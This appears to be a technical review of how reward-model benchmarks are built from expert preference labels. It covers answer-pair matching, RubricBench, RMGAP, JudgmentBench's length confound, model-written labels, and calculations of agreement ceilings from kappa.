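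Eleven annotators from a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese, labelled the answers after eight hours of training. They scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic and 0 unusable. A pair entered the benchmark if the scores from at least two of three annotators ranked its answers the same way, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no large difference in length or other obvious confounder.

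| Type of model | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| LLM judges, prompted without examples | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 81.8% for generative reward models, but only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, achieved it, and only on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two generative models, from the same RM-R1 series, scored between 50% and 63%. The LLM judges also had to justify their choices, so writing out an assessment can't fully explain the best model's lead. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier.

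Not all the scalar models were guessing, either. RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, far above what chance would produce on 1,200 items. Two other scalar models have identical published English results in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out only raises the mean to 53.5%.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies by genre. One scalar model scores 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests the genre has only 11 pairs. The comparison would then be between 2 correct out of 11 and 8 out of 13, which is too few pairs to say much about poetry.

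The screening removes many of the faults that make a bad answer easy to spot, so a reward model trained to detect errors has much less to use. The answers are matched on length more loosely than the paper's description implies. The preferred English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long preferred answers account for much of the difference, and the medians are 962 and 792. A preference for long answers would probably have helped a model here, so it is a poor explanation for the scalar models' low scores. It may have contributed to the best model's high score, and the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer would show how much it contributed.

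Tighter matching that discarded every pair of unequal length would also remove some real differences in quality, since some stories are better because they are longer. No matching can remove differences that nobody measured, such as a phrase that one of the 20 models uses often. Some obvious faults probably remain too, because the rejected Chinese answers average a score of 1.1, and a score of 1 covers awkward wording and rigid templates.

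### Making the cues misleading: RubricBench

Matching is meant to make surface cues useless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, looked for pairs on which the cues point to the wrong answer. They chose 1,147 pairs from existing collections, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
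- The rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, or has better formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- LLM judges that wrote out their reasoning about the pair made at least two different kinds of mistake, such as inventing a step or losing track of an instruction.

In one item, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. One answer assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The other asks for the rate, and the human label marks it as better. A judge that rewards answers for looking complete wrongly picks the first.

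Several judges did worse than guessing on the full RubricBench set. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro reached 57.3%. These scores are low partly because of how the pairs were selected. If a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and a benchmark builder keeps all 200 mistakes but only 130 of the correct judgments, the judge's score drops from 80% to 39%. RubricBench shows which pairs current judges get wrong, but its scores don't estimate how often judges are wrong in ordinary use.

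Reversing a cue can also create a new shortcut. If the longer answer lost in every pair, a model that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. This is less of a risk for RubricBench because a pair can qualify without any misleading cue, but a builder who selects pairs only on length should include some in which the longer answer is better. Nearly half of RubricBench is code or scientific reasoning, so only part of it concerns open-ended questions.

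### Changing which style is right: RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user wants something different. It describes style on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. Each of the 1,097 items has four answers with different style profiles, written by models from a pool of seven. Any two of the four profiles must be at least 8 steps apart, summed across the scales, out of a possible 20.

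A language model then read all four answers and wrote four new prompts, each designed to make a different answer the right one. For a question about what armed robbery means, a request for a precise legal definition suits the terse, highly formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop suits the casual, wordy one. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 prompts per item.

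This controls for preferences that don't depend on the prompt better than matching does. For any two of the four answers, a reward model that always scores longer answers higher is right under the prompt written for the longer answer and wrong under the prompt written for the shorter one. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 50%, and it picks the best of the four 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models and configurations. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters did best on pairs, getting 69.97% right. The much larger Qwen3-235B did best at picking the right answer out of four, with 49.27% accuracy. When prompted to rank all four answers together, Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar model.

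These preferences don't come from users, though, because language models wrote the prompts and the answers. Language models also did most of the quality control, and people inspected a random 20% of the data. RMGAP therefore measures whether a reward model follows an explicit request about style. For the carbon-price question, RMGAP could test whether a reward model ranks answers differently for a finance minister and for a class of 15-year-olds, but not whether the model can judge the argument for a tax.

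### Same conclusion or opposite conclusions

For a contested question, the builder also has to decide whether the two answers should reach the same conclusion. Suppose the carbon-price question, about a small exporting country with 60 large plants, has these four invented answers:

- *Tax, well argued.* With 60 plants, permits would rarely change hands and their price would jump about. A tax gives exporters a price they can plan around, at the cost of not knowing the total emissions in advance.
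- *Tax, badly argued.* The neighbours charge nothing for carbon, so permits would drive factories abroad. (So might a tax.)
- *Permits, well argued.* A cap fixes the total. Free permits for exporters protect them without removing the incentive to cut, and a minimum and maximum price keep a thin market stable.
- *Permits, badly argued.* Permits are better because they give companies a predictable price. (That is the advantage of a tax.)

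They make six pairs. To see what each pair measures, assume that good argument adds 2 points to an answer's score for every economist, and that a conclusion the economist already supports adds 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these probabilities:

| Answer X | Answer Y | Tax supporter picks X | Permit supporter picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, good | Tax, bad | 88% | 88% |
| Permits, good | Permits, bad | 88% | 88% |
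| Tax, good | Permits, good | 73% | 27% |
| Tax, bad | Permits, bad | 73% | 27% |
| Tax, good | Permits, bad | 95% | 73% |
| Permits, good | Tax, bad | 73% | 95% |

When both answers recommend a tax, the bonus for the conclusion applies to both, so the economist's opinion makes no difference. When two equally good answers reach different conclusions, the preference depends only on the bonus. A panel with four tax supporters for every permit supporter would favour the tax answer 64% of the time, and a reward model that agreed with the majority would get credit for sharing its politics. Strong enough opinions can also override quality. With a bonus of 3 points instead of 1, permit supporters would usually choose the bad argument for permits over the good one for a tax.

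Toledo and colleagues paired only arguments on the same side, to reduce the influence of the annotator's own opinion. Their arguments were at most 36 words long and their annotators were crowd workers, so this was an easier test of the method than one with experts and full answers. The calculation above may also overstate how well the method works with real readers, because someone who dislikes taxes may find every argument for a tax weak and see little difference between the good version and the bad.

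Same-conclusion pairs also can't test whether a reward model penalises poor conclusions. In the version of the carbon-price question with only 3 plants, for example, recommending permits without addressing how few companies could trade them would be a serious fault. Pairs with opposite conclusions can test this, provided the builder keeps only those on which tax supporters and permit supporters choose the same winner. Pairs of equally good answers with opposite conclusions can also show, across many questions, whether a reward model consistently favours one side. For these pairs, experts need only confirm that the answers are equally good.

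It is hard to get language models to write pairs of answers that reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, Kim and colleagues found that 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with only 9.1% of the models'. Two models that both recommend a tax will often give the same reasons, so the economist can only choose between their wordings. The benchmark's builder can ask economists to write some of the answers, or assign each model different reasons to use.

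## How expert preferences are collected

Once the pairs of answers exist, the benchmark's builder recruits experts, gives them questions in their field and records which answer they prefer. The builder also decides who counts as an expert, whether experts may call a tie and whether they must give reasons. These choices affect what a label means and how much it costs. Cost is the main reason that expert-labelled benchmarks are small and that some builders use a language model to label the pairs instead.

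### The first study of experts and long answers

Before 2023, researchers who compared long answers mostly relied on crowdworkers, who often couldn't tell whether an answer about biology or law was correct. For the first targeted study of how to evaluate such answers, Xu and colleagues hired experts through the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates needed at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it, such as teaching. Of the 35 people who took a paid trial, 13 met the standard and were willing to continue. They planned to have three experts in each of seven fields, but only biology and history got three, while chemistry, law and computing had one each.

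The experts judged 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Of these pairs, 75 compared a popular human answer with one from GPT-3, and the other 65 compared a popular human answer with a less popular one. For each pair, the expert chose one of the two answers, marked whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph to explain it. Each judgment took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. All 260 judgments cost $845.

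The experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 61.8% of the time, averaged over the seven fields. They chose it in 90% of comparisons in economics and law but only 24.4% in history, where the human answers were much longer. The law figure comes from one person's choices on ten questions.

To find out what experts value, Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations by experts and 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers, who more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. The most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to understand.

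The experts filled in a form with prompts to comment on factual errors and on any part of the question that an answer had missed, which probably accounts for some of this difference. The crowdworkers could skip the explanation, and theirs averaged 46 words, compared with 174 for the experts. The two groups also judged different questions. The counts are therefore weak evidence that experts care more about accuracy, though experts surely catch errors that other readers miss. One expert noticed that an answer wrongly said blood thinners break down blood clots.

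Xu and colleagues also tested whether 12 automatic metrics could predict the experts' preferences. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with reference answers, matched the experts' choice on 58% of pairs. BLEURT, which uses a language model to compare an answer with the reference answers, matched it on 62%. Always picking the longer answer matched it on 68%, and a GPT-3 model trained on crowdworkers' preferences on 69%. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed about 80% of the time.

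With at most 129 pairs, a gap of a few points between metrics means little. Current reward models are also far stronger than anything in that test. But the length rule's result still shows how well a model could match these experts without understanding the answers. Xu and colleagues concluded that a single score for overall quality isn't meaningful and that evaluations should measure qualities such as completeness and accuracy separately.

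### Ties, reasons and presentation

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents written by a language model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, five experts, four of them computer scientists, ranked research reports from automated systems.

| | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
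| Experts | 13 in seven fields | 51 attorneys | 5, four with doctorates |
| Shown together | Two answers | Two documents | Three reports |
| Ties | No, but experts could mark a choice as difficult | No | Yes |
| Comments | Required | Optional | Ratings on separate criteria in some sessions |
| Time | 15–30 minutes per pair | Median 1.9 minutes per pair | 45–50 minutes per three reports |
| Pay | $3.25 per pair | Mostly $100–150 an hour; some worked unpaid | About $31 an hour |

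If experts can't declare a tie, every comparison produces a usable label. The attorneys' instructions were to go with a slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss. But the data then doesn't distinguish a coin toss from a firm preference. Xu and colleagues preserved this distinction by asking whether the choice was difficult, which takes almost no extra effort and lets the builder drop the difficult pairs or report them separately.

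If experts can call a tie, a benchmark's builder has to decide how to score agreement when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* counts this as a disagreement and reports that two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. It also reports 82.9% agreement if such cases earn half credit. The second figure can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%.

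Asking experts to write down their reasons takes time, but it lets the benchmark's builder check the labels. Suppose an economist prefers the answer that recommends a carbon tax. They may have chosen it for how it handles a permit market with few traders, for its clearer prose, or because they favour taxes. The label would be the same in each case, but a sentence of explanation would show which reason applied.

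*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* converted every report to one format so that experts wouldn't favour a system for its style. The experts then tended to rank reports from one commercial system, Elicit, lower than the automated scores did. The paper suggests that the conversion may be part of the reason, because it changed the layout Elicit had intended. A uniform format can make an answer worse if the answer relies on its layout, such as a comparison set out in a table.

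### Preferences against rubric scores

An expert can score each answer separately against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, instead of choosing between two answers. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to represent work at large law firms. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to write to a client about what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. Court results can't supply the labels for such work because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

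To test the methods fairly, the researchers needed to know which documents were better without relying on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions of each document at each of three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to the same level. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences between levels realistic. They were also fairly small. GPT-5.4, as a judge, preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67.

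The attorneys had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, an attorney received one document from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. The two methods alternated from task to task, and attorneys could skip tasks outside their field. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in about 242 hours, which the paper values at $48,500.

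The researchers pooled all the attorneys' judgments. The table shows in how many of the 30 tasks each method then put the two levels in the intended order. Random guessing would do so in about 15.

| Levels compared | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 | 18 |
| Excellent above good | 25 | 16 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 | 17 |

Rank correlation measures how well each method recovers the intended order, from 1 for an exact match to −1 for a complete reversal. Across the paper's tasks, it averaged 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric scores. Preferences were also faster to collect, with a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison against 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

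Individual attorneys were much less reliable than the pooled result of 0.908. A single preference matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores of two documents matched it 54.2% of the time. Pooling accounts for the difference, since each of the 90 comparisons (three for each task) received about 17 preferences. If every attorney independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better document, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. A benchmark that asks one attorney about each pair would get labels only as reliable as those single preferences.

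Pooling judgments helps much less if the error is in the rubric, because everyone who uses it makes the same error. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels one criterion at a time, both documents received the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons. A document can earn the point by stating the right rule, whether its analysis is deep or shallow.

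Attorneys with 4 to 7 years of experience agreed with the intended order, preferring the higher-level document, 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior attorneys may have judged less carefully, or they may have wanted something different from a legal document, such as a shorter one. If they wanted something different, the intended order is a poor standard for judging them, and a benchmark builder who recruits mostly junior attorneys will get different labels from one who recruits partners.

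### Objections to JudgmentBench

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers by quality. But one of Nagl's two objections to the experiment with attorneys is that its prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real documents are mixed. One might be thorough but unclear, while another is precise but leaves out an issue. Choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give clarity, which the attorneys seldom had to do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contested questions, where experts disagree mainly about how much each consideration should count.

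Yang and colleagues tested documents with mixed qualities, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. It recovered the intended order in 58% of pairs when it compared the documents and 45% when it scored them. Comparing had about the same advantage on the original documents. No attorney judged the mixed documents, so the test doesn't show how attorneys handle them, which anyone building a benchmark with expert labels needs to know.

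Nagl's other objection is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the poor result may come from these particular rubrics. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. This suggests that the rubrics measured something relevant but may have given too little weight to qualities such as judgment and nuance.

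Nagl also cites a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student answers from four US law school exams. GPT-5 closely matched the professor's grades when it scored answers with the professor's own rubric, and comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric did not improve the match. This suggests that, with a good rubric, scoring answers individually can work as well as comparing them in pairs. But the grader was a model, so the study doesn't show whether a better rubric would do the same for attorneys.

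Another criticism is that a preference alone gives students no reasons and no grade that is independent of who else took the exam. This is a serious problem for an exam but matters less for a benchmark of reward models, because measuring pairwise accuracy requires only a ranking of two answers.

### How much of the preference was length

The most serious doubt about JudgmentBench, raised by its own follow-up experiment, is that the attorneys might have been responding to length as well as quality. Excellent documents were longer than good ones, and good ones longer than intermediate ones, so always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

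To find out, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the attorneys and reversed the difference in length within each pair. They kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one, so that, for example, a weaker document that had been 400 words shorter became about 400 words longer. Across 300 comparisons, the attorneys' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, meaning they more often chose the document that was meant to be worse.

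The researchers used a simple model to separate the effects. Let L be the advantage of being longer, in percentage points, and Q the advantage that comes from everything else. The excellent document was longer at first and shorter afterwards, so

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about two-thirds. The estimate for Q is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

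The attorneys may have been biased toward length, or the rewritten versions may have been better as well as longer, since longer legal documents often cover more exceptions. Yang and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two explanations.

However, the attorneys judged so quickly that they may have used a shortcut. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads roughly 460 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the original comparisons, one document was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. An attorney could have already read one or both documents in an earlier comparison for the same task, but many must have skimmed. Xu and colleagues' experts, who had to explain each choice, spent at least 15 minutes on much shorter answers.

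Benchmark builders can limit the problem by matching the two answers for length, requiring a sentence of explanation, and discarding judgments made too quickly for anyone to have read the text. These steps all raise the cost per label. Preferences were cheap to collect for JudgmentBench, but they may not be for a benchmark that needs careful judgments.

### Matching questions to experts

Someone with a degree in computer science is an expert on only some questions in the field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tested how much this matters by giving its experts questions in three ways. At first, the researchers assigned questions at random. Later, four of the experts sorted the remaining questions into those within, near or outside their own area, and each received five, mostly from within it. Finally, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from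 their own research.

The experts' rankings could then be compared with automated scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the LLM judge and scored each report on four measures: how many of the expected points it covered, how much of it was relevant, whether its citations supported its claims, and whether its claims had supporting citations. The report with the higher average won, but a small gap counted as a tie. Because each comparison had three possible outcomes, chance agreement is not 50%.

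| How experts got their questions | Pairs | Agreement with the LLM judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 600 | 51.6% |
| Chosen by the expert | 60 | 65.0% |
| Written by the expert | 75 | 57.3% |

The paper concludes that the LLM judge is more like a researcher who knows the general area than a specialist. This is plausible, since a specialist may know that a smoothly written paragraph misses the main dispute in the field, but the samples are too small to establish it. The fall from 65.0% to 57.3% is 39 of 60 pairs versus 43 of 75, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The conditions also differed in more than the questions, because the one with expert-written questions added a mathematician to the group and replaced one of the systems that wrote the reports.

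A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence. Where an expert and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, the researchers showed the expert the judge's reasons. The expert could then keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Experts who had chosen their questions from a list and experts who had written their own firmly kept their answers about equally often, in 15 to 17% of cases. But those who had chosen from a list switched to the judge's answer more often, while those who had written their own more often called the difference subjective. A benchmark builder should therefore collect the expert's label before showing them any model's assessment, particularly if the question is only close to the expert's own work.

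Experts who judge answers to their own questions may favour answers that match their views on contested issues. An economist who has published in favour of carbon taxes, for example, knows what a good answer on the subject should contain, but may also have a view about what it should conclude. SciArena can have the same problem, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. One remedy is to have one specialist write the question and another, with different views, judge the answers.

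An expert's overall choice also doesn't show which quality mattered to them. On the questions that the experts had chosen, their overall rankings matched the judge's coverage scores on only 25.0% of pairs. When the same experts rated coverage directly, the match rose to 58.3%, so the first figure was low largely because it compared overall rankings with scores for coverage alone. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Separate ratings show these differences, but they raised the time for three reports from about 45 minutes to 90.

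Even separate ratings can mislead if the expert and the judge assess different material. At first, the experts and the judge picked claims from each report separately and checked the citations for those claims. When both checked the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether claims had enough support and 75% on whether each citation was relevant.

### Labels written by a model

Experts label too slowly for large datasets. One expert spending 15 minutes on each of 33,000 pairs of responses would need 8,250 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Builders commonly train reward models on that many pairs, so many use a strong language model to pick the better response in each pair and have people check a sample.

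*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 33,000 pairs of answers for training and 1,500 for testing. The tasks were to answer questions from web pages, describe restaurants from structured data and summarise news articles. For each prompt, two models picked at random from 12 wrote the answers. OpenAI's o3 then compared the two answers for invented facts, completeness, wordiness and, on the web questions, citation of sources, with instructions to give the first two more weight. It judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict became the label.

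To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 pairs from each of the three tasks and had three people who had majored in journalism compare the answers. The majority agreed with o3 on 77% of the web questions, 83% of the restaurant descriptions and 82% of the summaries, an average of 81%. Journalism is reasonable training for judging a news summary, but these judges were not specialists in the subjects of the web questions, and in all three tasks anyone can check the answers against a supplied source text. The 81% average is therefore weak evidence of how often o3 would agree with economists about the carbon-price question.

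It also limits what a score on the test set can show. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on o3's labels agreed with o3 on 85.9% of the test pairs, more often than the human majority did. The reward model could have reached this higher agreement by learning what people value or by learning o3's own habits.

Suppose the 81% holds for the test set, so that o3's label is wrong by human standards on 19% of pairs. The reward model differs from o3 on 14.1% of pairs. Its agreement with people would be 95.1% if o3 was wrong on all of those pairs, and 66.9% if o3 was right on all of them. The best existing reward model in the comparison matched o3 on 78.1% of pairs, so its agreement with people could be anywhere from 59.1% to 97.1%. The model that scores lower against o3 could therefore agree with people more.

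Model-written labels also favour judges that resemble the model that wrote them. If o3 tends to prefer answers with a certain structure, a judge from the same company may share that preference and score higher as a result. Experts who filter the labels, as for DeepResearch RewardBench, can remove such errors but don't correct them.

The same caution applies when a benchmark uses the intended quality of the answers as the label, as JudgmentBench does with its three levels. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the document that was meant to be better in 89.0% of comparisons, while Yang and colleagues' attorneys did so in 66.9%. Because these rates differ by about 22 percentage points, the model would score at most about 78% if the attorneys' choices were the labels instead.

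A few hundred human labels are enough to avoid most of this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used their 300 human-checked pairs only to validate o3. Scoring each reward model directly on those pairs, excluding any it had trained on, would estimate its agreement with people to within about five percentage points. If specialists checked the pairs instead of journalism graduates, the scores would measure agreement with experts.

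## What a label means when experts disagree

Experts often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a benchmark's label may depend on which experts its builder asked. How much this matters depends on why they disagree and how evenly they split. An even split limits how well any reward model can score much more than a lopsided one does, but when only a few experts judge each pair, it is hard to tell which kind of split a benchmark has.

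### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is how often two experts who judge the same pair of answers choose the same one. Three experts form three pairings. All three pairings agree if the vote is 3–0, but only one does if it is 2–1. With three experts per pair of answers, raw agreement is therefore the share of unanimous votes plus a third of the share of split votes.

Two people who choose by tossing coins also agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

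$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 when experts agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. (Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two raters.) If experts pick the first and second answers equally often, P_e is 50% and κ is 2P − 1. The correction is larger when one option is much more common. Two reviewers who each call 90% of answers safe would agree 82% of the time by chance, so raw agreement of 85% gives a κ of only 0.17.

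*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports agreement on 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs (κ = 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8%. Human reviewers and a language model had first removed reports with evident errors or disorganised citations and kept the best two for each question. Agreement would probably have been higher on less evenly matched pairs.

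Agreement also varied by topic, and was highest for law (κ = 0.503) and science and technology (0.476) and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The paper's explanation is that law and science are easier to verify. The difference in raw agreement is modest, with about 75% in law and 67% in the arts. Because the experts took turns across the questions, a legal question did not necessarily go to a lawyer, so some of the disagreement may come from gaps in knowledge.

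### Why 71.4% is not an upper bound

The same paper argues that 71.4% is a practical upper bound on accuracy for any model trained on its experts' labels, because the experts disagree on about 29% of pairs. Its best model reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limitations.

A short calculation shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a share p of experts prefers answer A. Two randomly chosen experts agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

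$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a fraction p of experts prefer answer A to answer B, a model that always picks the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen expert with probability max(p, 1 − p). No model can do better without information about which expert it will be compared with. If 80% of experts prefer A, two randomly chosen experts agree 68% of the time, but the best model matches a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. The model scores higher because it always picks the majority answer, while a randomly chosen expert picks the minority answer 20% of the time.

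The model's advantage is (2m − 1)(1 − m), where m = max(p, 1 − p). This is zero when experts are unanimous or evenly divided and positive otherwise, so the ceiling is at least the published 71.4%.

Two extreme cases show how much higher the ceiling could be. In the first, experts split evenly on about 57% of pairs and agree unanimously on the rest. In the second, they split about 83 to 17 on every pair.

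| | Even splits and unanimity | Every pair splits 83–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three experts are unanimous | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Best possible match with one expert | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Best possible match with a majority of three | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Best possible accuracy on pairs with a 2–1 vote | 50% | 82.7% |

Both cases fit the published figures equally well. Three experts can only vote 3–0 or 2–1. The chance of a 3–0 vote is 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the chance that two experts agree is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Both chances depend only on the average of p(1 − p), so the share of unanimous votes adds no information beyond the raw agreement.

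The study scored its model against majority votes, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.4% to 92.1%. The model has achieved about 73% of the possible improvement over guessing (50%) if the ceiling is 71.4%, but only about 37% if it is 92.1%. The claim that little room for improvement remains therefore depends on how experts split on each pair, which three votes are too few to determine.

In the first case, every 2–1 vote comes from an even split, so the majority is a matter of luck and no model can predict it better than chance. A reward model that clearly beat 50% accuracy on the existing labels for these pairs would rule out that case. A fourth vote on each pair would also help distinguish the cases, since it would produce 2–2 ties on about 21% of pairs in the first case and 12% in the second. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

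The same reasoning gives a range for the ceiling on any benchmark where experts choose the two positions equally often. The ceiling against a single expert's label lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2. The range against a majority of three experts has the same lower end and a higher upper end.

| Two experts agree | κ | Ceiling against one expert | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
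| 60% | 0.2 | 60–72% | 60–81% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 70–82% | 70–91% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80–89% | 80–96% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 90–95% | 90–99% |

The experts Xu and colleagues hired agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so the best possible model would have matched any one of them on 80 to 89% of pairs. A reward model can therefore match experts more often than they match each other without knowing more about the subject than they do, because it may only have learned which answers are popular.

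### Twenty-five ratings per answer

With many votes per pair, a benchmark's builder can see how often annotators disagree and how evenly they divide. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements of each answer and each pair of answers for 50 of the Infinity-Chat prompts. Annotators rated 15 answers to each prompt from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also compared 10 pairs of answers per prompt and marked each preference as strong or weak, which added 12,500 judgements.

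The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all 25 annotators give an answer the same rating and 2.32 bits, the maximum on a five-point scale, when each rating gets five votes. Entropy was high for most pairs, but the pattern of votes varied widely between pairs, and on some pairs every option had about equal support. Real splits therefore probably lie between the two extreme cases above. However, these are everyday chat requests, and experts on contested questions may split differently.

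Jiang and colleagues then checked how closely models' scores followed the average human rating. They tested six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, four LLM judges (including GPT-4o), and 56 language models. A language model's score for an answer was based on how predictable its text was to the model. For all three types of model, the correlation with human ratings was weaker among answers of similar quality, and among answers on which people disagreed, than across all answers.

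Part of that fall would happen even if the models judged these answers as well as they judge others. Suppose human averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model's score equals the human average plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the model's scores and the human averages is then 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, whose averages have a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation drops to 0.45, though the model's errors are no larger. Selecting for disagreement also narrows the spread of averages, because an answer with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 averages about 3.

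Some of the subsets are also too small to give a precise estimate of how badly models handle disagreement. For the language models, the correlation was typically about 0.36 across all 750 answers and 0.17 across the 123 with the most disagreement. Removing 18 of those 123 reduced it to about 0.06.

When people rate two answers about equally, a reward model should too, or training will favour one of them for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models often fail to do this. A more direct test would check whether the gap between the model's scores for two answers shrinks when people disagree.

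### Causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* made that check and also sorted disagreements by cause. It used two datasets of paired chat answers, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). It counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were disputed, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

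The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes in four classes. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
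| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

For example, two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators may prefer different answers because they want different amounts of detail, even if they agree about which necklace is better. Most of the causes in the table, with errors as the main exception, are similar differences in what people want, which is a reason not to treat disagreement as random error.

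The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, which probably explains why safety is a common cause there but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

A question is contested when experts disagree about how much weight to give each consideration. None of the ten causes covers this kind of disagreement, so a benchmark of contested questions needs a category for it. The benchmark should have as few pairs as possible in most of the other categories.

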